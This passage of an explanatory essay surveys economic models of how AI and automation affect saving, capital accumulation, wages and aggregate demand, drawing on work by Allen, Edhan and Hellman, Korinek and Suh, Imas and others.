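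The outcome is different if there are services that robots cannot provide. At first, better robots still lower wages by drawing investment away from the machines workers use. But once robots are so productive that people stop making the goods robots can make, everyone works in services, and further progress can raise wages. Robot owners spend part of their growing income on services, and because the supply of services is limited, their price rises. Wages rise with it, so workers save more and buy more robots.

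Whether this is enough to start lasting growth depends on Θ. With the parameters that Sachs and colleagues use in their first simulation, capital grows without limit in the robots-only phase if Θ exceeds about 7.6, which is a return of 6% a year over a 35-year generation. The simulation raises Θ only from 1.25 to 2, or from 0.6% to 2% a year, and this leaves later generations worse off. Sachs and colleagues call the overall pattern a "noisy U", in which welfare tends to fall and then rise as robots improve, with ups and downs on the way. In one simulation, the first three advances do lasting harm and the fourth starts permanent growth.

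A society that stopped automating halfway might therefore be left with the lowest wages. But wages would recover in this way only if people kept spending a fixed share of their income on human services, however cheap robot-made goods became, and did not come to prefer AI tutors and robot nurses.

In both this paper and the one by Sachs and Kotlikoff, every generation can benefit from better machines if the government taxes the gains of the old and passes enough of the money to the young. In the first simulation of *Robots: Curse or Blessing?*, this requires a tax of about 70% on capital income.

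### Do wages have to fall?

Automation does not necessarily lead to poverty in a model with separate generations. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026), AI replaces workers in some tasks but makes them more productive overall, and both wages and the returns to all kinds of capital rise. Wages fall only if AI and labour are much closer substitutes than standard estimates suggest. However, the paper studies a temporary improvement in AI, and estimates based on earlier machines may be a poor guide to systems that can do most of a job.

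In *Robot arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) make a more general case against the pessimists. Under fairly weak assumptions, new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers, and average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have. The argument assumes that when better technology makes investment more profitable, saving increases the supply of capital enough to bring the return back down. Benzell and colleagues dispute that assumption, so the two results do not contradict each other.

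The historical data give the pessimists only partial support. Benzell and colleagues point to the falling labour share, which has several other possible causes, and to a fall in American capital per worker of about 0.5% a year after 2011. But employment was then recovering from the financial crisis, and rising employment reduces capital per worker even if nobody saves less. Their model also implies rising interest rates, whereas real rates had been falling since the mid-1980s. Benzell and colleagues call this a riddle and suggest that some other scarce input, which neither software nor ordinary workers can replace, may be holding back the demand for capital. Rates have risen since 2020, but Christensen and Rudebusch found that AI news does not explain the increase.

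### Families that plan for their descendants

The argument fails if families plan for all their descendants, as though each family were one person who would live forever. Economists call such a family an infinitely lived household, and many standard growth models assume that everyone belongs to one.

In the main simulation of "Robots Are Us", the return on capital rises from 2.8% to 4.4% a year, but the young still save a fifth of their income. A higher return makes saving more rewarding but also reduces the amount people need to save for retirement, and under the preferences that Benzell and colleagues assume, the two effects cancel out. By contrast, an infinitely lived household that would just maintain its capital at a return of 2.8% would save more at 4.4%, until the additional capital pushed the return back to 2.8%. Benzell and colleagues accept that a shortage of capital would correct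 itself in this way.

Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, show how much this one assumption can change. In their model, output is

Y = K^α (N + P)^(1−α),

where K is ordinary capital, N is the number of workers and P is the number of robots, each of which does the work of one person. Investors buy robots and ordinary capital in whatever proportion makes the two equally profitable. The amount of ordinary capital per worker or robot is therefore constant, and so are the wage and the return on capital, however many robots there are.

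Suppose the wage is 50 and workers save a fifth of it. If saving comes only from wages, each worker puts aside 10 in every generation, and capital per worker never grows. If households also save part of their income from capital, each new robot adds to the income they save from, and with the same technology the economy can grow for ever without further technical progress. Gasteiger and Prettner find that stagnation persists if they add a third generation, bequests or robots that are imperfect substitutes for workers. They do not regard stagnation as the likely outcome, and say that which model fits better is an empirical question.

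Benzell and colleagues answer it by citing research on families, much of it by Kotlikoff himself. In 1992, Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Kotlikoff used American survey data on parents and their grown-up children. If a family pooled its resources, each member's consumption would depend on the family's total income, not on who earned it. They found that it depended heavily on each member's own income. In a later study, they looked at parents who were already giving money to a child. A fully altruistic parent who became a dollar richer while the child became a dollar poorer would give the child one more dollar. The actual increase was less than 13 cents.

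This is good evidence that most families do not behave like infinitely lived households. It is weaker evidence about capital, because a small minority owns most of it. A family with a few thousand dollars in the bank has little effect on investment, whether or not it plans for its grandchildren. The owners of large fortunes have far more effect, but ordinary household surveys include few of them.

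In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff has since restated the case with AI in mind. He mainly attacks an influential 2018 model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which people keep finding new tasks as machines take over old ones. Kotlikoff objects that AI can now invent products too, and that few people ever could. He also objects to the model's infinitely lived households, which in effect share the gains from automation with the descendants who lose their wages. He writes that real owners spend their capital before they die, or move it abroad if they have too much to spend or fear the government will take it. He says one journal after another has rejected "Robots Are Us" as too conjectural.

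Kotlikoff's point about moving capital abroad is weaker than his other points. His model has no foreign trade, so a shortage of capital raises the return on investing at home. If capital could cross borders, that higher return would attract foreign savers and give domestic owners a reason to keep their capital at home, unless they feared confiscation more than they valued the profit.

In "Robots Are Us", firms sell everything they make, and the problem is that the young cannot afford enough capital. He also describes the danger as a world in which nobody can afford what robots produce. That sounds like a lack of spending, which would be a different problem, and more saving would make it worse.

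Even households that plan indefinitely may end up with less capital. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that live forever but cannot insure against losing their skills. In the bad scenario, automation makes existing equipment obsolete, raising annual depreciation from 6% to around 18%. A small group collects the profits from automation, and displaced workers find it harder to retrain. Capital and consumption both end up lower than without automation. In a second scenario, with broader ownership, less obsolescence and larger productivity gains, both end up higher. Bayraktar calls the bad scenario a stress test and places the present American economy near the boundary between the two, based on rough proxies.

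Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, thinks the conditions for an actual fall in output are too extreme to be likely. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to respond, and pension funds or sovereign wealth funds could invest where households did not. Imas also reports Benzell's clarification that separate generations are only one way to get the result, and that any lasting shift of income from savers to spenders would have the same effect, even in a fully automated economy.

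Whether the people who gain from automation save their gains therefore matters more than how far ahead households plan. In "Robots Are Us", those people are retired and save nothing. If they saved enough, the income from machines and other capital could pay for further automation without any saving from wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines this possibility.

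## Can the income from machines pay for more machines?

Unlike the retired owners in "Robots Are Us", most real owners save part of their income, and so do the companies they own. Whether their saving can replace saving from wages depends on how much they save and how much investment is needed for automation.

### Saving from wages and from profits

The Cambridge economist Kaldor (1956) linked total saving to the division of income:

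S/Y = a + (b − a) × P/Y.

Here S/Y is the share of income that the economy saves, P/Y is the share that goes to profits, a is the saving rate on wages and b is the saving rate on profits. In the earlier example of displacement, workers saved 10% of wages and owners saved 35% of capital income, so b − a was 0.25 and moving 10 from wages to capital income raised saving by 2.5. If the two rates are equal, the division of income between wages and profits does not affect saving.

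Kaldor expected b to be larger than a because most profits go to companies first, and companies keep a large part of any increase as reserves, not because owners are rich. A shift towards profits would therefore raise saving even if everyone owned the same number of shares.

Kaldor himself used the equation to explain profits. He assumed full employment and that firms first decide how much to invest. Prices then rise relative to wages until profits are large enough to supply the saving needed to fund that investment. If people save half of profits and nothing from wages, an economy that invests 20% of its output must have a profit share of 40%, and raising investment to 21% raises the profit share to 42%. Kaldor paraphrased a similar theory by Michał Kalecki as "capitalists earn what they spend, and workers spend what they earn." On this view, a boom in data-centre construction could lower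 the labour share before the data centres had automated anything. Most economists who model automation instead assume that technology determines how income is divided, which in turn determines saving.

Luigi Pasinetti pointed out in 1962 that workers who save come to own capital and receive profits themselves. Suppose an economy grows steadily at 3% a year, and a separate class of capitalists lives only on profits and saves 60% of them. For their wealth to keep pace with the economy, the return on capital has to be 5%, since 60% of 5% is 3%. Workers' saving does not appear in this calculation. It affects how much of the capital workers own, but not the long-run return, unless they save so much that they end up owning nearly everything. In Pasinetti's model, then, if workers stopped saving, the main long-run effect would be on who owns the machines.

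### Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution is the best-known case in which profits may have financed an economic transformation while wages lagged behind output. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) uses estimates in which output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as this period of slow wage growth was ending. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

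During the pause, the profit share doubled from about 20% to over 40%, and the return on capital rose from around 10% to over 20%. Household budgets from the period suggest workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6% of their profits and landowners 13.8% of their rents. At these rates, an increase in the profit share from 20% to 40% adds almost 4 percentage points to investment, though a fall in the share of rents subtracted more than 1 point. Investment actually rose by about 5 points, from 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s and 1840s. Allen thinks canal and railway building added some investment beyond what the shift in income explains.

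In Allen's account, the pause ended because profits had paid for enough capital. New technology had made capital more valuable, and employers could not easily do without it, partly because every new industrial job also required housing and streets. While capital was short, its owners took most of the gains. Once the supply of capital had caught up with the technology, further progress raised wages as well. Population growth made the shortage worse. When Allen simulates the same period without population growth, wages rise almost in step with output.

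Some economic historians do not accept that wages paused. Gregory Clark argues that wages grew faster than Allen believes and output more slowly, so workers gained the most. Allen replies that wages also pause in Clark's own series. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts finds that the purchasing power of wages grew more slowly than output, but that labour's share of income changed little. Both can be true because the goods workers bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made. If Crafts is right, the shift to profits was smaller and explains less of the rise in investment.

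Even on Allen's figures, Britain never had to replace workers' saving, because workers saved hardly anything. Pensions and home ownership have since made workers' saving more important. The machines of 1840 also needed people to run them, so capital accumulation eventually made workers scarce. Machines that replace people entirely might not have that effect.

### The breakaway condition

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman ask when an economy no longer needs workers' saving to continue automating. They distinguish ordinary capital from artificial labour (robots and software that do people's work). Output is

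Y = K^α M^(1−α), with M = [(1 − β)HL^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^(1/ρ).

K is ordinary capital, L is human labour and Λ is artificial labour. β is the share of tasks that firms have automated, and H is the boost that AI gives people in the tasks they keep. ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily artificial labour can replace people. M combines the two kinds of labour.

Owners of ordinary capital receive a share α of output. The rest is payment for labour of both kinds, of which a fraction q goes to the owners of artificial labour and 1 − q to people. Each type of income has its own saving rate. The breakaway surplus is

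B = s₁αY + s₂(1 − α)qY − R,

where s₁ and s₂ are the saving rates on income from capital and from artificial labour. R is the investment that continued automation requires: replacing worn-out capital and artificial labour, maintaining the AI that helps people, and automating further tasks at some minimum pace. Workers' saving is deliberately left out. When B reaches zero, the economy has arrived at automation breakaway, the point at which saving from machine and capital income alone can pay for continued automation.

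An example economy has output of 100, a capital share of 0.3 and required investment of 15. Owners save 25% of both kinds of non-labour income, and people save 12% of their earnings. Saving from non-labour income is then 25% of (30 + 70q), or 7.5 + 17.5q.

| q | People's earnings | Non-labour saving | Workers' saving | Breakaway surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 7.5 | 8.4 | −7.5 |
| 0.2 | 56 | 11.0 | 6.7 | −4.0 |
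| 0.43 | 40 | 15.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 19.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first, workers supply about half of the required investment. Breakaway comes at a q of about 0.43, when workers still earn 40% of output. Automation could then continue even if workers stopped saving, although the economy would still need their work.

The result depends heavily on the share of their income that owners save. At 25%, they need an income of 60 to save 15. At 20%, they need 75, so breakaway comes only when people's earnings have fallen to 25. At the 19.6% that Allen estimates for British capitalists, earnings must fall to about 23. At 15%, owners need the entire output of 100, and at any lower rate the economy never breaks away.

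### How automation can lower output and still pay for itself

Automating another task affects non-labour saving in two ways. It changes total output, which Edhan and Hellman call the output effect, and it moves income from people to the owners of artificial labour, which they call the income-composition effect. The income-composition effect can outweigh the output effect.

Suppose the economy in the table has just reached breakaway, with owners receiving 60 and people 40. Firms then automate tasks that machines do rather badly. Output falls from 100 to 96 and people's earnings fall from 40 to 30, leaving owners with 66. With their former 60% share of output, owners would have received 57.6 and saved 14.4, down from 15. Their larger share raises their saving to 16.5. Although society as a whole is poorer, owners' saving still covers the investment that automation requires, as long as that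 requirement has risen by no more than 1.5.

In the model, automation lowers output when firms assign more tasks to artificial labour than there is artificial labour to do them well. Edhan and Hellman do not explain why firms would do this. A firm that pays the going price for people and machines normally has no reason to automate a task that a person does more cheaply. It might do so if the tax system favoured machines, or if it expected them to improve and wanted to be ready before its competitors. The example is therefore not a forecast, but it is a reason not to treat breakaway, when automation pays for itself, as proof that automation is making society richer.

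Breakaway can occur whether wages are rising or falling. If the set of automated tasks stays fixed, more artificial labour raises people's total earnings when the elasticity of substitution between artificial labour and people is below 1/α, where α is the capital share, and lowers them when it is above. With a capital share of 0.3, the threshold is about 3.3. In both cases the owners' income grows, which increases non-labour saving.

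Total earnings can also fall without pay falling in the jobs that remain. If a job consists of ten tasks and firms have automated 90% of all tasks at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten still needs a person. At 99%, the chance is about 10%. As automation nears completion, the number of jobs that still need a person and total human earnings shrink at about the same rate, apart from changes in productivity. The few people who still have jobs might therefore be paid as well as before, or better. Their pay would do little for saving, because saving depends on total earnings.

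### Reaching breakaway and staying there

An economy can reach breakaway and then lose it if the investment requirement grows faster than non-labour saving. Edhan and Hellman show that an economy stays in breakaway only if, whenever the surplus of non-labour saving over the investment requirement is about to disappear, the next step of automation raises that saving by at least as much as it raises the requirement.

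Income from machines may struggle to cover the investment needed towards the end of the transition. In Edhan and Hellman's simplest version, the cost of automating tasks at a steady pace is proportional to 1/(1 − β), where β is the share of tasks already automated, so it doubles each time the share of remaining tasks halves. If the required investment is 15 when half of all tasks are automated, with 13 for maintenance and 2 for new automation, then at 90% the 2 has become 10 and the requirement is 23. At 95% the requirement is 33. Even if owners received all output and saved 25% of it, output would have to grow by about a third from its original level before they could supply this. The cost need not rise if the pace slows as fewer tasks are left, which Edhan and Hellman also allow for.

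Machines that wear out quickly are another obstacle. If a firm adds servers worth 10 and a quarter of them wear out each year, replacing them costs 2.5 a year. If owners save 25% of their non-labour income, the servers have to add 10 a year to that income to cover replacement, a gross return of 100%. If only 5% wore out each year, a return of 20% would be enough. In practice, firms set money aside for replacements before they count their profits, so owners of short-lived equipment probably save more than 25% of their gross income.

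Investors may also stop relying on workers' saving before they have to. Workers' money usually reaches firms through banks and funds, which adds costs, and switching to other sources takes time. According to Edhan and Hellman, investors who expect wages to shrink should therefore start switching early, while workers' saving is still worth more to them than it costs.

All of these results assume constant saving rates. Owners might save more of their income as they got richer, or less if rising share prices made them feel rich enough. The model also attaches saving rates to types of income, not to people, so it makes no difference whether a billionaire or a pensioner receives the income from artificial labour. Pasinetti's objection to Kaldor applies here too. If everybody owned an equal share of artificial labour, they might save only 12% of the income from it, as they do with their wages.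 In the example, if the owners of ordinary capital still saved 25%, breakaway would then come only when people's earnings had fallen to 7.5, instead of 40.

Edhan and Hellman do not calibrate the model to data, and the figures of 25%, 12% and 15 are only illustrations. The model therefore cannot be used to judge how close any country is to breakaway. That would require estimates of how much people and companies save out of each type of income, and of how much investment it takes to keep automation going.

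### Machines that build machines

Breakaway is about finance, and is different from the technical ability of machines to reproduce themselves. In the simplest case in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, machines can do everything people can, and each machine can build A new machines a year. If owners save a share s of output and a share d of machines wears out each year, the stock of machines eventually grows at a rate of

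sA − d.

Suppose that A is 0.5 and d is 10%. If owners save 25% of output, the stock of machines grows by 2.5% a year. If they save 15%, it shrinks by 2.5% a year. The machines could still make more machines without human help, but the owners are using too many of them to make consumer goods.

If A keeps rising, growth accelerates. The number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second. Trammell and Korinek ask whether falling saving could prevent this. They note that higher returns might lead people to save more or less, and that automation moves income between people who save a lot and people who save little. But if an investor plans ahead indefinitely and returns rise without limit, waiting becomes so rewarding that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. The exception is an investor who becomes less willing to postpone consumption as their consumption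 grows. The argument does not cover owners who will soon die and leave nothing to their heirs, which is why "Robots Are Us" can have both high returns and little saving.

Natural resources might slow the process. If land and other things that nobody can produce earn 5% of output, Trammell and Korinek find that growth no longer accelerates without limit. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards. Technical progress of 1% a year would make output grow by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in an economy where capital earns a third of output and cannot replace labour.

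### The race between automation and capital

Saving enough to continue automating is not the same as saving enough to keep wages up. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine the second problem. In their model, a unit of capital and a worker are equally good at an automated task, and only people can do the rest. Workers are scarce, and earn more than the machines, as long as capital per worker is greater than

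Φ/(1 − Φ),

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With 80% of tasks automated, this takes 4 units of capital per worker. With 90% it takes 9, and with 95% it takes 19. If there is less capital than that, some people have to work alongside machines at automated tasks, and they earn no more than a machine does.

Korinek and Suh derive the saving rate that would exactly offset the effect of automation on wages. In their calibration, machines can do about 61% of tasks at the start. If machines take over the rest at an even pace over 20 years, the initial rate is about 4% of output, on top of what is needed to replace worn-out capital. If it takes only five years, the initial rate is about 16%. By the time machines can do 80% of tasks, an economy that still had its original capital stock would need to save about 20% of output in the slower case and 78% in the faster one. Once machines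 can do every task, no saving rate can offset the effect on wages.

The outcome is more favourable if some tasks always remain for people. Wage growth in the long run then depends on the fraction of the remaining tasks that firms automate each year. With the parameters from their simulations, Korinek and Suh's results imply the following rates.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
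|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after wages collapse |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9% a year, because there is plenty of capital. Beyond that, capital accumulation cannot keep up. These growth rates are high because each unit of capital in the simulations can produce half its own value in a year once labour is no longer scarce. Slower accumulation would lower both thresholds. Natural resources also matter more here than in the analysis by Trammell and Korinek. If 10% of output goes to the owners of natural resources, wages peak after about 10 years even in the "business as usual" scenario, and labour stops being scarce after about 25.

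In the scenario with a single large bout of automation, capital catches up by about the ninth year and wages start to grow again. The slump is short compared with the 60 years of Engels' pause, partly because capital in the model is very productive. It is also because a single representative household both works and owns the machines, so a fall in wages does not take income away from the people who save.

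### How long wages might take to recover

*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) assumes that workers spend everything they earn and capitalists do all the saving. Automation therefore cannot cause a shortage of saving by lowering wages, and output rises in every version of the model. Sachs and his co-authors assumed the reverse about who saves. Berg and colleagues consider their own assumption more realistic because many American wage-earners live from one pay cheque to the next.

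Wages can still fall for a long time. In one simulation, robots become three times as productive, mostly over the first 15 years. Capitalists buy robots instead of the buildings and equipment that make workers more productive, so the stock of this ordinary capital falls by 4% in five years and does not exceed its original level until year 14. Wages do not recover until year 20. In the long run, wages are 24% higher and output is 71% higher than at the start, but the labour share falls from 61% to 44%.

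In the version of the model where robots can do only some tasks and workers can move freely to the others, wages still stay below their starting level for 27 years in the main simulation, and for 38 years if robots are closer substitutes for people. Across the variations that Berg and colleagues tried, the slump usually lasts between 12 and 51 years. Making it easier for firms to install new capital shortens the slump but also deepens it, because they buy robots faster too.

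Whether there is a slump at all depends largely on how easily firms can replace ordinary capital with labour, whether human or artificial. Edhan and Hellman assume an elasticity of 1 between capital and labour, so more artificial labour lowers people's earnings in their model only if the elasticity between artificial and human labour is above 3.3. Berg and colleagues usually assume 0.5 for capital and labour, which lowers that threshold to about 1.4. They roughly estimate the elasticity between robots and people at 2.1, using American data for computers and similar equipment, and cite another estimate of 3.3. More artificial labour would therefore initially lower wages in their model, but not in Edhan and Hellman's. Estimates based on older machines may be too low for modern AI.

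Averages can hide permanent losses for some workers. When Berg and colleagues assume that robots replace only low-skilled workers, skilled wages rise by 56–157% in the long run and low-skilled wages fall by 26–56%. Low-skilled workers' share of national income drops from 31% to between 8% and 18%.

The closer robots come to being perfect substitutes for people, the longer wages take to recover. In one simulation with very close substitutes, recovery takes 142 years. With perfect substitutes, wages never recover. They end up about 13% lower in a simulation where capitalists keep reinvesting and their income grows without limit.

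## Could the problem be too much saving and too little spending?

Owners who keep reinvesting need somebody to buy what their machines make. Most of the models so far assume that firms sell everything they produce and that whatever households do not consume becomes new capital. But if automation moves income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners, who save much of it, sales might fall. Firms that cannot sell their current output have little reason to build more machines, so the economy would have more saving than it could use.

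### From Keynes to Martin Ford

Keynes argued in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936) that the gap between what a community produces and what it could produce tends to widen as it grows richer. A poor community consumes most of its output, so modest investment is enough to employ everyone, while a rich one consumes a smaller share and needs more investment to do the same. Keynes concluded that, in the conditions of his time, saving by the rich was more likely to hold back the growth of wealth than to promote it.

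The software entrepreneur Martin Ford applied the idea to automation in a 2009 book, *The Lights in the Tunnel*. He argued that workers are also customers, so an economy that replaces them with machines loses its market, because machines cannot replace them as consumers. Ford (2013) writes in *Why Robots Are Worse for the Economy Than You Think* that a toy robot may use batteries, but its owner needs an income to buy them. In an online comment, Ford adds that the steel General Motors buys does not count towards GDP until somebody buys the car. That is true of steel, but national accountants count General Motors' purchase of a robot as investment, and it supports output just as a household's purchase does.

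The economist Robin Hanson made a different objection on the blog Overcoming Bias: if a smaller share of income goes to labour, a larger share must go to capital. Sales would therefore collapse only if the owners of capital neither consumed their extra income nor found anything worth investing it in.

### Imas's model

Imas describes an island where too little spending becomes a problem. It has 100 workers, who catch fish and pick coconuts, and 10 owners, who each eat 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and want no more. When machines take over fishing, the workers all pick coconuts and may be better off, because fish are cheaper. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

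The formal version depends on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of an extra unit of income that a household spends. Workers spend 90% of extra income and owners spend 20%. Households also have some baseline consumption, κ, which does not depend on their income. If m is the average marginal propensity to consume and there is no investment, output is

Y = κ + mY, so Y = κ/(1 − m).

With a labour share of 60%, m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Advanced AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. Cheaper goods raise baseline consumption only slightly, because people already have most of what they want.

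| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| Average marginal propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38/0.38 = 100 | 40/0.765 ≈ 52 |

If firms went on producing 100 after the change, households would buy only 63.5. Firms would cut production to 63.5, but this would also cut incomes, and households would then buy only about 55. Production and spending would keep falling until both reached about 52. Workers' income would have fallen from 60 to less than 3, while owners' income would have risen from 40 to about 50, even though the economy would have shrunk by almost half.

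Imas then adds investment. Suppose firms always invest 15% of output and baseline consumption is 23. Output is then 23/(0.38 − 0.15) = 100 before AI and 23/(0.765 − 0.15) ≈ 37 afterwards. If firms had continued to invest 15 regardless of sales, output would have fallen only to about 50. It falls further because weak sales lead firms to invest less, which reduces sales further. Owners now lose as well, since their 95% share of 37 is only about 35.

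Households would buy only 46.5, so investment would have to rise to 53.5 to keep output at 100. Imas assumes the capital stock is three times output, or 300. Besides replacing what wears out, this investment would have to expand the stock by about 13% in the first year.

Imas may assume that owners save more than they really would. Lecture slides by Sufi show estimated saving rates of 51% for the top 1% of American earners and 37% for the top 5%. These are averages, and people may save a larger share of extra income than of the income they already have. Still, if owners spent half of their extra income, the investment needed to keep output at 100 would be 37% of output. China has invested around 40% of its output for most of the past two decades, though it was catching up with richer countries and had cities and factories to build.

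### Why firms would automate anyway

A firm that replaces its workers saves their wages but loses only a small part of its own sales, since most of those workers shop elsewhere. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) works out how much owners would have to spend to make up for the lost sales. As a share of the money that automation saves them, it is

λ(1 − η)w/(w − c),

where w is the wage, c is the cost of the machine that replaces the worker, η is the fraction of lost income that workers recover elsewhere, and λ is the share of income they spend on the industry's products. Say the wage is 100, the machine costs 60, workers recover 30% of their income, and they spend half of it on these products. The industry loses sales of 35 and saves 40, so owners must spend 87.5% of the saving on its products. If the machine costs 70, the saving is only 30, and even spending all of it is not enough. However, the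 condition leaves out spending by the people who receive the money paid for the machine.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) finds a similar conflict in a model of a whole economy. Automation raises the capital share from 40% to 43% and potential output by 10%. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate unchanged, actual output ends up about 7% lower than before automation. With initial output set at 100, workers' income falls from 60 to 53 and capital income stays at 40, so firms as a group gain nothing, even though each had a good reason to automate. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity".

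### How far the labour share would have to fall

Imas doubts that AI would shrink the economy, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way first. How far it would have to fall depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. In the version without investment, output stays at 100 only if the labour share is at least (0.8 − κ/100)/0.7.

| Baseline consumption after AI | Labour share below which output falls |
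|---|---|
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | Output never falls |

With Imas's baseline consumption of 40, a decline from 60% to just under 57% would be enough to shrink the economy. The argument that only an extreme collapse in wages could do so therefore holds only if people respond strongly to lower prices.

Imas gives a second reason to expect that they would, which is that people keep finding new things to want. Air conditioning and video games were once new, and AI may create products that appeal even to the very rich, such as treatments that extend life. Imas uses artificial light as an example of satiation, because its price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s but people did not buy 40,000 times as much. A reader of the essay replied that consumption of light per person had risen about 13,000-fold, which suggests that satiation can take a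 long time even for a single product.

History also counts against a simple version of the model. In that version, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 52% would lower output by 13% if baseline consumption stayed the same. The American labour share has fallen by about eight points since 1980, yet output has more than tripled. The comparison is rather unfair because the model describes the short run, but it raises the question of what happened to the extra saving.

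### Where the savings of the rich went

Much of the extra saving by rich Americans has financed borrowing by other households and the government. According to *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020), the top 1% have saved more each year since 2000 than they did in the 1960s and 1970s, by about 3% of national income. Their saving has exceeded the country's net investment, which is investment beyond replacing old capital. Yet net investment did not rise, while the bottom 90% saved less and the government borrowed more.

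To find out who had lent to whom, Mian and colleagues traced assets through the financial system. A rich household may lend to the government indirectly, for example, by owning shares in a company that keeps its cash in a money market fund that holds government bonds. Almost two-thirds of the increase in the top 1%'s accumulation of financial assets was debt owed by households and the government. Between 1982 and 2007, the net debt of the bottom 90% grew by 39% of national income, and the top 1% financed about 30% of that growth. In a later version of the paper, Mian and colleagues conclude that the rich mainly financed middle-class borrowing before 2008 and federal debt afterwards.

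Rising inequality appears to explain the additional saving better than the ageing of the baby boomers does. Mian, Straub and Sufi's *What Explains the Decline in r\*?* finds that, among people born in the same years, the top 10% save between 10 and 20 percentage points more of their income than everyone else. The top 10%'s share of income has risen by almost 15 points since the early 1980s. If 15% of national income moves to people who save 20 points more of it, saving rises by 3% of national income, close to the paper's estimate of 3 to 3.5%.

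A glut of this kind can exist even if total saving does not rise. If the rich save more and lend the extra to households that consume it, total saving is unchanged, but interest rates have to fall to persuade those households to borrow. In Kaldor's equation, a shift towards profits raises saving and therefore investment. This leaves out the possibility that the shift finances other people's consumption instead.

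Debt can support spending only for a while. Borrowers later pay interest to people who save much of it, which lowers spending and interest rates further. Mian, Straub and Sufi (2021) call this "indebted demand" in their paper of the same name. When borrowers owe enough, the economy can get stuck in what they call a debt trap, where spending is weak and interest rates cannot fall further. Automation could make the problem worse, because lenders would be reluctant to lend to households that have permanently lost their wages. The government might then be the only large borrower left.

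### Can interest rates fall far enough?

If saving exceeds investment, the usual remedy is a lower interest rate, which makes more projects profitable and saving less attractive. But the rate needed for full employment, called the natural rate, may be too low for a central bank to reach, because people can hold cash instead of lending at a rate far below zero. A nominal rate of zero is a real rate of −2% when inflation is 2%, but it would be a real rate of 5% if AI made prices fall by 5% a year. Keynes thought the practical floor for long-term rates might be as high as 2 or 2.5%, because of uncertainty about future rates and the cost of bringing lenders and borrowers together.

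In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a central bank that can cut rates freely turns the slump into a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' consumption eventually exceeds its original level because output grows by more than the labour share shrinks. When Fornaro and Wolf add a floor of zero on the real rate, the central bank eventually reaches it, and output falls short of potential. However, the real rate in their model starts only half a percentage point above the floor. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, the Federal Reserve's main rate was between 3.5% and 3.75% in August 2026, which leaves far more room for cuts.

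Imas is more sceptical about cheap credit, arguing that it does little when workers have no income to spend and owners already have enough. Tyler Cowen disagrees in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He expects remarkable new products to keep people spending, falling prices to make their money worth more, and investors to put cheap credit into AI. He also asks where AI companies' revenue would come from if nobody could afford their products. Falling prices help people with savings more than those with neither savings nor a wage, and they make existing debts harder to repay.

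In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht (2026) replies to a popular scenario by the firm Citrini Research, in which AI produces "Ghost GDP" that never circulates through the economy. He points out that every dollar of output is a dollar of somebody's income, and that owners' saving finances investment such as data centres. This rules out ghost output but not a slump, because income equals output in Imas's example both when output is 100 and when it is 37. Albrecht's stronger argument is that prices adjust and that spending on data centres is itself demand. Anyone who predicts that AI investment will boom while total spending collapses has to explain how both can happen at once.

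High saving by owners might even be what the economy needs. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, owners value wealth for its own sake, and the long-run interest rate is

R = ρ/(1 + θW),

where ρ is their impatience, W is their wealth and θ is the strength of their desire for it. If ρ is 6% and θW rises from 1 to 2, the interest rate falls from 3% to 2%. The economy can then support a larger capital stock, including more of the ordinary capital that people work with, so wages rise even as the labour share falls. Caballero and Imas both assume that owners save a lot. They reach opposite conclusions because Caballero's owners turn their savings into productive capital, while Imas's firms see no customers for what more capital would produce.

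The economy would therefore contract outright only if owners wanted little more, interest rates could not fall enough, few new projects were worth financing, and the government did nothing. Imas expects political pressure for more social insurance or shorter working weeks before output shrinks. A milder drag on growth is more plausible, since it requires only weaker versions of these conditions.

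### Telling the two problems apart

Wages may fall and investment may be low both in an economy with too little saving, like the one in "Robots Are Us", and in an economy with too much, but the two differ in other ways.

| | Too little saving | Too much saving |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates | Rise | Fall |
| Existing machines and buildings | In full use | Partly idle |
| Main obstacle to investment | Cost of funds | Lack of customers |
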